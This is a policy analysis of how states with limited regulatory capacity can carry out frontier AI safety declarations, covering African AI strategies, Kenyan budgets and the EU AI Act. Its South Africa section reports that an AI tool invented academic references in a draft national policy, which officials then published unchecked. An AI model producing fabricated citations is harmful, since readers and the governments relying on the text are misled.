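# Implementing frontier AI safety commitments in states with limited regulatory capacity

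## What the declarations ask of the states that sign them

Governments use the term "frontier AI" for the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day and the systems that companies build on them. The same model may write software, translate a court document and answer a nurse's question about a dose. Only a few companies, mostly in the United States and China, train such models, because training takes very large numbers of specialised chips, the electricity to run them and engineers who are scarce everywhere. In a 2025 note that the Paris Peace Forum publicised in *A multinational effort needed to preserve technological sovereignty on advanced AI* (2025), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors warn that countries without the models or the hardware must "choose between dependence and weakness".

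Most states use frontier AI developed elsewhere. A bank in Nairobi or a hospital in Kigali may depend on a model whose developer, the company that trains and supplies it, has no office in the country. The bank or hospital is the deployer, which puts the system to use and bears the consequences of its faults. Since November 2023, governments have tried to address the risks through a series of declarations, which are political statements without legal force or penalties. Some signatories have little regulatory capacity, meaning the staff, money, legal authority and bargaining power that a state needs to make and enforce rules.

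Officials in those states inherit declarations that their governments have already signed, and need to know what these require. The verbs are a good place to start. A government that "recognises" or "notes" something accepts it as fact but takes on no task. When it "encourages" or "calls for" something, it is asking others to act. When it "resolves" or "intends" to do something, it announces its own action, usually without a date. "Commits" is about the strongest verb a political text uses.

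### The texts in order

Twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed to the Bletchley Declaration at the first AI Safety Summit, held in England on 1 and 2 November 2023. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda were the only African states among them. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) defines frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models, and some narrower dangerous ones, that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". A model at the frontier in 2023 is now far behind it, so a state that copied this definition into a statute would need someone to keep revising the list of models it covers.

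In the Bletchley Declaration, governments "resolve" four times to cooperate: to work together, to intensify cooperation on frontier risks, to support a research network and to keep up a dialogue. The wording on domestic policy is softer, with an agenda that "will focus on" shared understanding of the risks and on each country's own risk-based policies. It allows approaches to differ with national circumstances and legal frameworks. The declaration has no deadline, no reporting duty and no clause on ratification or entry into force. "Signing" is a loose word for what the governments did, since the text ends with a list of "the countries represented" and no ministers' names.

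Ministers from 27 countries and an EU representative issued the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) on 22 May 2024. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda joined again, but China, which had been present at Bletchley, did not. The ministers mostly use verbs such as "affirm", "recognise", "encourage" and "intend". Their most concrete undertaking, as Computer Weekly reported in *27 nations and EU to set red lines on AI risk*, is to work together to identify the thresholds at which a model's risks would be unacceptable without safeguards, and to develop safety testing that works across borders.

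This statement is easily confused with the Seoul Declaration (UK government, 2024), published a day earlier by the leaders of only ten countries and the EU. The same eleven signatories also issued the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (UK government, 2024), and at Bletchley they had joined ten companies in a separate chair's statement, *Safety Testing* (UK government, 2023). No African state is on any of those three lists. The low-capacity signatories joined the general texts but not the ones about testing, although Kenya did join the International Network, the group of government bodies that test advanced AI, when it began in November 2024.

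Safety received less attention at the next two summits. The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*, issued in Paris in February 2025, covers only civil uses of AI. The United Kingdom refused to sign it, partly because it lacked "practical clarity" on global governance, ITPro reported in *UK and US reject Paris AI summit agreement*. The United States did not sign either, and its vice-president, JD Vance, warned the summit against over-regulation.

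The best evidence that the Paris statement is not legally binding is the Council of the EU's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025), which files the matter as "Approval of an NBI", a non-binding instrument. The member states still voted on it, and the Council's *End of written procedure* (2025) records that every delegation had voted in favour by the evening of 6 February, four days before the summit opened. A ministry with three lawyers can follow this example by keeping a one-page record of what kind of text a declaration is, who approved it and which office is now responsible for it.

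The New Delhi summit followed on 18 and 19 February 2026, the fourth in the series and the first in the Global South, as Nolan (2026) noted in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*. The United States, Russia and China all signed the declaration, according to NewsX's *What is Delhi AI Declaration*. CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* describes its principles as voluntary and arranged under seven pillars. One pillar is "Secure and trusted AI", and most of the others concern access, skills and growth. Several AI companies also made separate promises in New Delhi, outside the declaration.

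Published counts of signatories differ for both declarations. For Paris, the Indian newspaper Business Standard gave 58 countries plus the EU and the African Union, while Climate Action's *Leaders from Government, Business and International Organisations make Commitment to Sustainable AI* (2025) gave 61 plus the EU and the African Union Commission. For New Delhi, the newspaper Greater Kashmir reported 88 countries and organisations, while Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives 91. Late endorsements probably account for much of the difference. An official should keep a dated copy of the host government's list and check whether it names the state itself, because an African Union signature does not make each member a signatory.

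On 21 September 2026 the President of the Republic of Finland published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), a shorter text outside the summit series. Leaders or foreign ministers of twenty countries and the president of the European Commission signed it, including William Ruto of Kenya and Cyril Ramaphosa of South Africa. The signatories "call for" action by companies (mandatory testing before release, independent evaluation), governments and regional bodies (common standards, shared reporting of serious incidents) and UN member states. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. Low-capacity states can make direct use of the line that governments should make sure countries in every region have access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation. Because Ruto signed, a Kenyan official can quote that line to the richer signatories.

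The most recent text is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November 2026, whose only connection to the Paris statement of 2025 is the host. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, and the statement remains open to new endorsements. Published a day later, the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine countries, adding Japan, the United Kingdom and Sierra Leone, and nine companies, omitting the Japanese developer Sakana AI. The wording also differs. In the Canadian copy, the signatories want quick results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The Dutch copy and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) also include "verification".

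Signing the Paris Call is a bigger step for Sierra Leone than signing the Bletchley Declaration was for Kenya, because its text uses the word "commit" and assigns some commitments specifically to governments. Policy makers "commit to offer secure and confidential channels" for whistleblowers who raise concerns about systemic risks, and they recognise a need for laws that determine who is responsible for large-scale damage. The Call is still a political text, and the Dutch government classifies it as a "Diplomatic statement". Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, pointed out that it has no shared risk limits and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. President Julius Maada Bio evidently wanted more than to be a signatory. His office titled its account *Sierra Leone's President Julius Maada Bio Calls For Stronger Global Cooperation* and added that he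 had demanded a greater African voice in global governance.

### What the companies promised

Sixteen companies made the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. They included OpenAI, Google and Meta and, according to TVC News, companies from China, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Governments hosted the summit and witnessed the commitments, but none is a party to them.

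Each company agreed to set thresholds at which it would consider a severe risk intolerable unless reduced. It also agreed to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025, explaining how it measures its models against those thresholds and what it does as a model approaches one. If no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold, the company promised not to develop or deploy the model.

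Each company sets its own risk thresholds. It may take advice from outsiders, including its home government, but no government approves the result. A company that breaks its commitments faces only embarrassment unless a law also covers the same conduct. The companies' safety frameworks are still worth reading for a deployer in Lagos, because they are often the fullest public account of the harms a developer fears from its own product.

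### Sorting the clauses

Once a state has the right text, its first task is to decide who would have to act to fulfil each clause. Some clauses require action only within the country. Others require action by other governments or the International Network. A third group depends on the developers, or on the few governments with real power over them, so a low-capacity state can ask for action but cannot deliver it. The table paraphrases the main clauses of the Bletchley and Seoul texts and classifies them this way.

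| Clause | Text and wording | Who has to act | What a low-capacity state can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify AI risks by national circumstances and law | Bletchley, "could include" | The state alone | List the uses of AI in the country that could do serious harm |
| Build a risk-based policy of one's own | Bletchley, agenda "will focus on" | The state alone | Adopt a short policy and name an office to run it |
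| Develop public sector capability and research | Bletchley, agenda | The state alone, with money from outside if it can get it | Train a few officials and fund a university group |
| Promote AI education and digital literacy | Seoul | The state alone | Put it into existing school and civil service programmes |
| Identify risks of shared concern | Bletchley, agenda | States together | Send in local evidence that others lack |
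| Support a research network on frontier AI safety | Bletchley, "resolve" | States together | Nominate a contact or an institution |
| Help developing countries build capacity | Bletchley, "welcome" | Donor states and recipients | Make a specific request, with a figure |
| Agree thresholds for unacceptable risk | Seoul | States together, with data from developers | Comment on which harms should count |
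| Make safety testing work across borders | Seoul | States together | Use the shared methods and report where they fail |
| Ensure the safety of unusually powerful systems | Bletchley, "affirm" | Developers | Ask for the test results before buying |
| Publish plans to measure and mitigate harmful capabilities | Bletchley, "encourage" | Developers, under pressure from their home governments | Read the plans and ask about the gaps |
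| Be accountable and transparent across the life of a system | Seoul, "encourage" | Developers abroad, deployers at home | Require it of local deployers |

The last row shows why the sorting has to go clause by clause and sometimes word by word. The Seoul ministers addressed developers and deployers together, but a Rwandan regulator has little power over a developer in California and a good deal over a bank in Kigali that deploys AI.

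An official then has to choose which clauses to start with. The state can carry out some clauses alone, and an auditor can check them, but a state with very few specialists may write a policy that is thin or wrong. Starting with the shared clauses brings in expertise from abroad, but it takes travel money and the time of the two or three people who understand the file, and a ministry can attend meetings for years without changing anything at home. It is probably better to do the small domestic tasks first, since a ministry that has listed its own risks has something to contribute at the meetings.

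### Two clauses worked through

Officials most readily cite the domestic half of the Bletchley agenda, in which governments agree to focus on "building respective risk-based policies across our countries", collaborating as appropriate. Under the declaration, this includes more transparency from companies developing frontier AI, evaluation metrics, tools for safety testing, public sector capability and scientific research.

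The word "respective" means that each state writes its own policy, and the qualifications about national circumstances remove any minimum standard. The list that follows mixes work for companies, work that states can share, and work that each state must do itself. Transparency depends on the companies, and a low-capacity state can ask for it but seldom force it. Metrics and testing tools are expensive to build, and there is no point in 28 states each building their own, so states should share that work. Each state still has to develop its own policy and public sector capability.

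The remaining task is manageable, and an outsider can check every part of it in an afternoon. The ministry makes one office responsible for the clause and finds out which public bodies, banks and hospitals already rely on frontier models. It then lists the few ways those uses could go badly wrong, names the existing regulator that handles each, and sets a date for a review.

The step usually goes wrong because the ministry is too ambitious. It copies the full Bletchley list into a national plan and promises evaluation metrics for dangerous capabilities that nobody in the country has the staff or the access to measure. The sign of this failure is a plan in which no action has a responsible officer, a budget line or a date. A ministry can also fail by leaving the clause alone because it is so soft, and it will then have to answer a parliamentary question by repeating the summit's text.

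The thresholds clause from Seoul needs different handling because it is a collective commitment. The ministers said they would work together to identify the levels at which a model's risks would be unacceptable without safeguards. That work cannot start without measurements of what the strongest models can do, which developers and a handful of government testers hold. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda signed the clause without having signed the Seoul leaders' text on safety science. None of them could set a threshold alone that a developer would notice.

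The other signatories have not set thresholds either. According to TVC News, governments and companies had agreed to define red lines for AI at the 2025 Paris summit, but the host emphasized opportunity and competition there. The Paris Call of November 2026 still set no common limits. An assessor should therefore not mark down a low-capacity state for having no thresholds.

A state without the means to test models can still tell the states drafting thresholds which harms would hit it first, and keep a record of what it sent and when. For example, a fraud campaign that empties mobile money accounts may be a national emergency in Kenya and a policing matter elsewhere. If the record is empty after two years, the state has left the clause on thresholds to others. If its ministry has published its own numerical thresholds, it has most likely copied them from a company's framework without the means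 to test models against them.

### Two misreadings

A common mistake is to read a company's promise as a duty of the state. The companies' commitments and the states' declarations from Seoul came out of the same summit in the same month and share much of their vocabulary, and press reports run them together. An official who reads that "Seoul" produced a promise not to release models above a threshold, and who knows that the minister was there, may report to cabinet that the country has made that promise. Drafters then write a bill that requires a local agency to stop releases in another jurisdiction. The Paris Call makes the mistake easier to make, because states and companies signed the same document and "we" sometimes means all of them. Under its clause on strict compliance with safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities", companies comply and authorities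 oversee. Officials can avoid the mistake by writing the name of the responsible party beside every clause before drafting begins.

A ministry can also make the opposite mistake and treat a company's promise as an obligation to the state. If a developer releases a model that it should have withheld under its own framework, Nigeria has strong grounds for complaint, but the Seoul commitments give it no claim in court.

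Reading a political statement as a treaty does more damage, because requesting a legal opinion and forming a committee can look like diligence. States make treaties to bind themselves under international law, and treaties typically use the word "shall" and include a ratification procedure and a date of entry into force. None of the summit texts has these features. Kenya's constitution makes treaties part of Kenyan law once Kenya has ratified them, and Nigeria's gives a treaty the force of law only so far as the National Assembly enacts it. The Bletchley Declaration contains nothing to ratify or enact. A regulator that cites it as the legal basis for a fine will lose, and a ministry that waits for parliament to ratify it before acting will never act. Any power to demand documents from a company, or to punish it, has to come from domestic law.

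## Taking stock: African AI strategies and the means behind them

Once a ministry knows which clauses its state can carry out alone, it has to find out whether it has the means. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda all have national AI strategies. A strategy records what a government would like to do and doesn't prove capacity, though officials are tempted to present it as proof. An official can assess the means in a few weeks by checking the payroll, the budget, the laws in force and how quickly foreign companies answer the government's letters.

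### The four parts of regulatory capacity

Skilled staff are the hardest part to count accurately. The useful figure is the number of people now in government posts who could read a developer's safety report, notice what is missing and write two pages on it for a minister. The number of officials who have taken an AI course is easier to report, but it can be high even when the same person heads every delegation. For each person counted, the official doing the count should note whether the post is permanent and how much of the week goes to AI, since three people who each give it one day in five amount to less than one full-time officer. The record should also include people who have left. Skills shortages weaken regulators as well as engineering teams, and the departure of trained people makes the shortages worse, according to the OECD's *AI governance in Africa*. The OECD, whose members are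 mostly rich economies, drew that finding from a workshop of senior officials from 12 African countries in Nairobi on 10 and 11 March 2026.

For every AI activity, the official should record three figures: what the government announced, what parliament approved and what the treasury released. The announced figure is the easiest to find and the least informative. The official should also record which salaries a foreign grant pays and when the grant ends, because a unit funded by a project usually closes when the project does. Officials at the Nairobi workshop described this problem in AI projects generally. Systems need monitoring, maintenance and retraining after the pilot phase, but stable funding for that work is often missing, and development aid is falling.

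For legal powers, the official lists what the state can make a company do: hand over documents, open its premises, stop a service or pay a fine. For each power, the official records the section of the act, the body that holds the power and the date that body last used it. If a regulator has not used a power for five years, its staff probably do not know how to use it. The size of the penalty also matters. Kenya's Data Protection Act of 2019 caps an administrative fine at Sh5 million or one per cent of a company's annual turnover, whichever is lower, so even a very rich foreign developer risks no more than about $39,000 per fine.

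A state's bargaining weight with an AI company is what the company would lose by ignoring it. Some of this can be counted, including paying customers, public contracts that include the company's model, and offices in the country. Kenya, for example, hosts research centres opened by global technology companies. The simplest way for a ministry to test its weight is to write to three developers whose models its public bodies use, ask each a specific question about safety testing, and record who replied and after how many days. The Nairobi workshop found few ways to influence systems that companies build and run abroad. It named taxes on locally earned revenue and conditions for entering the market, but called both partial.

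Finding the weakest of the four parts for each clause is more useful than adding them into a score. A regulator with strong powers but no staff cannot write the notice needed to use them, and a well-staffed unit without powers can only publish advice. Writing a risk-based policy mostly takes staff, but getting test results out of a developer before a purchase takes bargaining weight, which hiring more analysts will not provide.

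### What outside assessors have found

To take stock, a ministry can wait for an international assessment, hire consultants, or send two of its own officials to the regulators with a questionnaire. An international assessment carries authority with the finance ministry and lets a state compare itself with its neighbours, but the ministry doesn't choose its timing or its questions. Consultants are quicker, but most of what they learn leaves with them. The ministry's own survey is inexpensive and current, but the officials who write it have an incentive to overstate what the government can do. A state with only three people working on AI should probably do its own survey and check it against whatever outside assessment exists.

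UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, runs the best-known exercise of this kind. Its Readiness Assessment Methodology is meant to help states apply its 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI, with questions on law, society and culture, the economy, science and education, and technology. The legal answers give an official a fair start on the list of powers, and the education answers show where future staff might come from. The method hardly covers bargaining weight, and UNESCO did not design it to test whether a regulator could judge a developer's evaluation of a model's skill at cyberattacks. A state can appear well prepared on AI ethics and still have nobody who can understand a frontier safety framework.

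Kenya's government included its UNESCO results in its national AI strategy of March 2025. According to the OECD.AI Policy Navigator's entry *Kenya Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025–2030* (2026), the government set out to address skills gaps, fragmented governance, poor access to good data and too little investment in local research. It counted the Data Protection Act among the country's strengths.

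The Nairobi workshop addresses means more directly, because its participants have to carry out the strategies. Most African countries already have bodies with a relevant mandate, such as data protection authorities, telecoms regulators and sector supervisors, but these bodies have limited technical capacity to assess risks specific to AI. In most countries, clear mandates, coordination between ministries and ways of monitoring progress are only now emerging. The OECD advises examining existing data protection, consumer and sector laws before drafting new ones, and suggests that where capacity is limited, better enforcement of existing rules may achieve more than a new institution.

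This evidence is limited because governments were describing themselves, at an event that the OECD organised with French and British government agencies, and the OECD gives no staff numbers or budgets. The panels covered agriculture, local language models and regulation, and none focused on severe risks from frontier models. The agriculture panel concluded that success in farming depends mainly on good data, trusted channels of advice and prices that farmers can afford, rather than on frontier models. That is a good argument about tools for farmers, and an official could fairly take it as a reason to assign scarce staff to soil maps first. But it does not help a bank in Nairobi, whose customers face fraudsters with access to the strongest models on the market whether or not the bank buys one.

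### Severe risks in the strategies

Officials can use the Bletchley Declaration to assess a national AI strategy. It singles out cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of particular concern, and also warns about disinformation and AI systems that people fail to control. The African strategies deal mostly with growth, skills and ethics, so an official should check whether each one covers the declaration's four concerns and names a body responsible for them.

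The African Union's Executive Council adopted the *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* in Accra in July 2024. The strategy's section on safety and security begins by defining safe systems as those that outsiders cannot get into, that do not leak data, and whose operators find and contain breaches quickly. This is a definition of information security, so a model that works as its developer intended but helps a fraudster write messages to pensioners would meet it.

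The section then lists wider threats, including cyberattacks, fraud, impersonation, synthetic media that erode trust in government, and physical danger once generative AI is part of critical infrastructure and military systems. The AU credits the list to a paper that the UK government published for the Bletchley summit, so the continental strategy and the declaration draw on the same work. The section does not mention biological weapons or loss of control over a model, though it warns that an AI system could escalate a conflict by wrongly predicting one.

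The AU's undertakings are more specific than its definition. It plans to designate a centre of excellence on AI safety and security, which would analyse risks to the digital space, political systems and critical infrastructure. It also plans to set up an expert group on peace and security and hold an annual conference. It asks member states for regulatory instruments that address "advanced and complex AI Systems", the closest the recommendations come to frontier AI. The implementation period runs from 2025 to 2030, according to the OECD.AI Policy Navigator's entry *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026). A small state can hold the AU to these plans by asking which institution is the centre of excellence and whether it will read safety reports for members that cannot.

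Governments meeting in Kigali in April 2025 issued the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence. Its best-known proposals are a $60 billion Africa AI fund and an Africa AI council, and most of its commitments concern talent, data, computing power and markets. An official who has to implement a safety clause can use the declaration mainly to argue for funding, since it is reasonable to ask an AI fund to pay for a unit that can assess foreign safety evidence.

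Among the national texts, the Government of Kenya's *Kenya Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025-2030* (2025) comes closest to the Bletchley agenda. Its introduction lists automated cyberattacks, disinformation campaigns and unauthorised surveillance as dangers of misuse. One objective under its governance goal is to develop risk and safety frameworks through three projects: local safety standards, audits to apply them, and a national AI risk and safety institute. The indicator for all three is the number of standards, policies and regulations adopted, so the government could report success after adopting a single document, without setting up the institute or conducting an audit.

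Rwanda adopted its AI strategy in 2022, according to the OECD, a year before the Bletchley summit, so the strategy could not have been written to implement anything Rwanda has signed since. Rwanda also has national AI ethics guidelines, and a short, dated supplement on severe risks would do more to fulfil its commitments than a new strategy. Nigeria adopted its strategy in 2025, after the Bletchley and Seoul summits, with one pillar on responsible and ethical AI and another on governance. Its government is also developing Atlas, a model for the country's three major languages and Nigerian-accented English, and accepts that training at frontier scale would usually cost too much.

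Egypt attended neither the Bletchley nor the Seoul summit, but it has capacity that the African signatories could use. Its national Arabic model, Karnak, processes documents and supports services in public administration, and the state benchmarks the model and manages its risks throughout its life cycle. This experience leaves the people who benchmark Karnak much better placed to interpret other developers' results.

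Records of which African states have adopted AI strategies, and when, can be uncertain. The OECD lists Lesotho both among the countries that adopted a strategy in 2025 and among those still developing one, and it lists Zimbabwe as an adopter twice, under 2023 and 2026. An assessor should ask for the cabinet decision and its date before counting a state as having adopted a strategy.

In the table, a dash means that the OECD's overview gives no total.

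| Text | What bears on severe risks | Responsible body | Money | Carried out by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AU strategy, 2024 | Cyberattacks, disinformation, critical infrastructure, military escalation | AU Commission, with a centre of excellence to be designated | Mostly from African governments and firms | Adopted; implementation period runs to 2030 |
| Africa Declaration, 2025 | Little; mostly talent, data, computing power and markets | Proposed Africa AI council | Proposed fund of $60 billion | Fund and council announced |
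| Kenya, 2025 | Cyberattacks, disinformation, surveillance; a planned risk and safety institute | Ministry of Information, Communications and the Digital Economy | Sh152 billion over five years, not fully financed | Cabinet committee formed; consultation held on a draft policy |
| Nigeria, 2025 | Pillars on responsible AI and on governance | Federal communications and digital economy ministry | – | Work on the Atlas language model |
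| Rwanda, 2022 | Predates the declarations | Ministry of ICT and Innovation | – | National AI ethics guidelines |
| Egypt, 2020, updated 2025 | Risk management for the state's own model | National Council for Artificial Intelligence | –, though there are funds for data centres and wider access | Governance framework; Karnak in use |
| Lesotho, 2025 | Status of the strategy unclear | Communications ministry | – | No entry among the OECD's selected initiatives |

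### Kenya in numbers

*Kenya bets Sh152 billion on AI to become Africa's technology hub* (Njaaga, 2026) reports that Kenya's AI strategy will cost Sh152 billion (about $1.18 billion) over five years and that the government has not fully settled how to pay for it. The cost averages about Sh30 billion a year, or some 0.6 per cent of a national budget of roughly Sh4.8 trillion. Outside money will not close the funding gap on its own. In November 2025 the United Arab Emirates announced a $1 billion initiative for AI projects across African countries (Njaaga, 2026), which is less than the cost of Kenya's strategy alone.

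Njaaga's report gives the strategy's cost but no figure for what the Treasury has released. The government's planned funding sources include a national innovation fund, a share of the National Research Fund and private investors. To find the funded amount, officials can look for AI lines in the Treasury's printed estimates, then in the reports of the Controller of Budget, which tracks what Kenyan ministries spend. If neither has a line for the strategy, the funded amount should be recorded as zero, regardless of what ministers announced at the launch.

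The strategy's Sh152 billion total can also make safety look unaffordable, but most of it would pay for things like data centres, research hubs and training. If a specialist costs the state Sh6 million a year with overheads, a unit of five would cost Sh30 million, about a thousandth of one year's share of the total. A ministry therefore doesn't need to wait for the full sum before hiring people to read safety reports.

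Officials often use the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models, as a benchmark for scale. In 2025 the institute reported having about £66 million a year (roughly Sh11 billion) and more than 100 technical staff. That budget is over a third of what Kenya's whole strategy would cost each year. Kenya's Office of the Data Protection Commissioner, the closest the country has to a working AI regulator, is far smaller and does different work. It registers organisations that handle personal data, hears complaints and imposes fines.

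An official should compare the data protection office's approved posts, filled posts and yearly allocation, taken from the same budget papers, with the British figures. Those figures should not serve as a target, because money is only part of what the UK institute has. Developers also give it access to their models, some of them before release, because the United Kingdom is a large market, is home to Google DeepMind and has dealt with the companies for years. Kenya's data protection office would not get that access even with ten times the budget. The comparison does show how much testing Kenya should plan to leave to others, and how small a team it needs if the team's job is to read the others' test results.

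On 30 June 2026, President Ruto's Cabinet created a Standing Cabinet Committee on Artificial Intelligence to coordinate Kenya's AI policy across government and oversee the development of governance frameworks, as The Star's *Cabinet establishes AI committee to drive artificial intelligence agenda* (2026) reported. *The Standing Cabinet Committee on Artificial Intelligence*, from CIPIT, a law and technology research centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi, notes that Kenya's AI strategy had itself named uncoordinated priorities as a weakness. CIPIT considers the committee an important step whose value will depend on whether it connects Cabinet decisions to the regulators who carry them out. Ministers can settle a dispute over who pays, which no technical committee can do, but they cannot interpret a model evaluation.

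Three weeks later the ministry published a draft Kenya Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies Policy. It took comments for two weeks, from 21 July to 4 August, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Information, Communications and the Digital Economy opened consultation*. Khusoko, a Kenyan business site, explained that the draft also covers technologies such as blockchain, robotics and quantum computing if they meet two of four tests: rapid change, potential to combine with other technologies, gaps in existing law, and unresolved risks. Issaias and Khaoma, in *Kenya's AI governance framework continues to take shape*, point to the draft's roadmap for amending existing laws, which fits the OECD's advice.

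The ministry's public notice, *Call for Comments on the Draft Kenya Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies Policy* (2026), lists innovation, infrastructure, skills, sustainable development, economic resilience and strategic autonomy as aims, but not safety. CIPIT's account of the draft lists a national steering committee, a statutory council, a secretariat in the ministry, technical working groups, and sector and county bodies. It does not mention the risk and safety institute that the 2025 strategy had promised. An earlier CIPIT summary of the strategy, *Kenya's Efforts in AI and Implementation Plan*, had already said that Kenya would "potentially" develop the institute.

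States can create new bodies or use existing ones. A statutory council would give foreign governments and the International Network a single counterpart, and its mandate would survive a change of minister. But every new committee draws on the same few specialists, and a regulator that already has powers can act this year. For Kenya, the case for using existing bodies looks stronger. A steering committee, a council and working groups, all under a Cabinet committee, could take up most of the working week of the people who are meant to do the assessing. The same few people would then attend every meeting without making any decision that binds a company or a deployer.

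A Senate committee has since recommended shelving Kenya's AI Bill until there is a national policy, so more now depends on the draft (Whitehead, 2026, *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy*). A government technical committee has, however, addressed one danger named at Bletchley by proposing a national framework for defence against AI-enabled cyber threats, including deepfakes (Whitehead, 2026, *Kenya Committee Proposes National Framework to Counter AI-Enabled Cyber Threats and Deepfakes*). Meanwhile, Kenya is working with Australia, the United Kingdom and others on a further AI safety declaration, with a focus on children (Capital FM, 2026, *Kenya to lead African AI safety initiative*). The government has not yet evaluated its 2025 strategy. Doing so before signing another declaration would show whether the ministry has staff free to implement it.

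### South Africa's withdrawn draft

South Africa has more means than most of its neighbours, and its president signed the call for control of frontier models in September 2026. Its attempt at a national AI policy failed because of something any ministry could have checked. The Cabinet approved a draft on 25 March 2026, and the communications department published it on 10 April as an 86-page notice with two months for comment. iAfrica reported that the *Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026) proposed a National AI Commission, an AI Ethics Board and an AI Regulatory Authority.

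Two weeks later, the news outlet News24 found that several academic journals cited in the draft were "completely fictitious", according to ITWeb's *SA's draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026). The communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the document on 26 April. He said the failure was "not a mere technical issue" and had compromised the draft's integrity and credibility, SAnews reports in *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026).

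Malatsi later said that internal checks had not caught the problem before News24 did, and that nobody had disclosed the use of AI in compiling the references, which he called a "massive oversight", Channel Africa reported. In September he said "We didn't interrogate the bibliography", which Whitehead (2026) used as a headline. Malatsi also said he had given very robust feedback on the policy from the first draft onwards, according to *Hallucination-free (hopefully)* (Schutters, 2026). The text was therefore read attentively, but none of those readers opened the sources.

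Withdrawal was probably right, although it set the policy back considerably. Malatsi also said that much of the policy's content had not faced serious challenge, and the department could have corrected the reference list and carried on with the consultation. But when a tool has invented some of the references, a reader cannot tell which of the policy's claims rested on evidence, and a regulator that later relied on the policy in court would have had to defend it.

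The department suspended two officials as a precaution, and in May the minister appointed an independent panel to review the text and replace the flawed citations. According to ITWeb, the first plan was to take a new draft to Cabinet by November 2026 and publish it for comment in January 2027. By late October the Cabinet date had slipped to March 2027, with public comment to follow (van Rooyen, 2026, *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline*). On 24 November, *SA Officials Fail to Brief Parliament on AI Policy Redraft* (Whitehead, 2026) reported that officials had told Parliament's communications committee they had no mandate to brief it on the new text. As of early December 2026, the public has no new draft to read, and the fictitious references have delayed the policy by at least a year.

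One officer could have opened every reference in a few days. The check requires no knowledge of AI, so it is one of the few safeguards that a small ministry can apply as well as a large one. The episode also belongs on South Africa's own list of AI risks, because the department, as a deployer, relied on a system's output without checking it, and the state was harmed.

### A one-page stocktaking list

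Two officials can fill this in within a month. Each answer needs a date and a supporting document, and leaving an answer blank is more useful than guessing.

1. Declarations the state has signed, with a dated copy of each and the office now responsible.
2. Officials who can assess a developer's safety report: name, post, days a week on AI, end of contract.
3. What each of them wrote when handed a published safety report and given a week.
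4. Specialists who left in the past two years, and where they went.
5. For each AI project, the sums announced, voted, released and spent.
6. Salaries and projects that depend on a foreign grant, and the date when each grant ends.
7. Powers to demand documents, inspect, stop a service or fine: section of the act, body, maximum penalty, date of last use.
8. Ministries, banks and hospitals that rely on a frontier model, and which model.
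9. Public contracts that include such a model, with their value and renewal date.
10. Letters to developers in the past year, and the number of days before a useful reply.
11. The page of the national strategy that deals with cyberattacks, biological weapons, disinformation and loss of control, one entry for each.
12. Bodies that the strategy promised, with the number of staff each has today.
13. References in the current draft policy that an officer has opened and read, out of the total.
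14. For each clause the state can carry out alone, the weakest of the four parts of capacity and the person who will work on it.

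## Borrowing law from the European Union

Most drafters of AI law look first to the European Union. Its Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 is the most complete AI statute that any large market has passed, and a legislature can copy it for free in English, French or Portuguese. Lawyers call taking the structure or text of a law from another jurisdiction regulatory borrowing. The Act contains two sets of rules, and a state that copies only the better-known set will do almost nothing to regulate frontier AI.

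### Two sets of rules in one Act

The better-known rules sort uses of AI into tiers of risk. The Act bans a short list of practices in the top tier, such as scoring people on their social behaviour or inferring the emotions of employees at work. It also lists high-risk uses, including screening job applicants and judging whether someone is creditworthy. A company that supplies a system for one of these uses must manage its risks, document it, let humans oversee it and check that it conforms to the Act before selling it. For limited-risk uses, companies mainly have to be open with people, for example by telling them they are talking to a machine. Everything else is minimal risk and carries no new duties.

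A system's risk tier under the EU AI Act depends on its intended purpose. The same language model is minimal risk when it drafts a wedding speech and part of a high-risk system when it ranks job applicants. Classifying by purpose works for harms that come from a known use, such as a biased credit score, but it works badly for the dangers in the Bletchley Declaration, because developers don't market models for writing malware or designing pathogens.

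The other rules bind developers of general-purpose models, whatever the models are used for. Every developer that supplies such a model in the EU must keep technical documentation, give information about the model to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Some of these duties do not apply to open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run.

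A stricter set of rules covers models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk in any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic calculations). The developer has two weeks to notify the European Commission and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold. Developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them (including by having testers try to make them misbehave), assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft.

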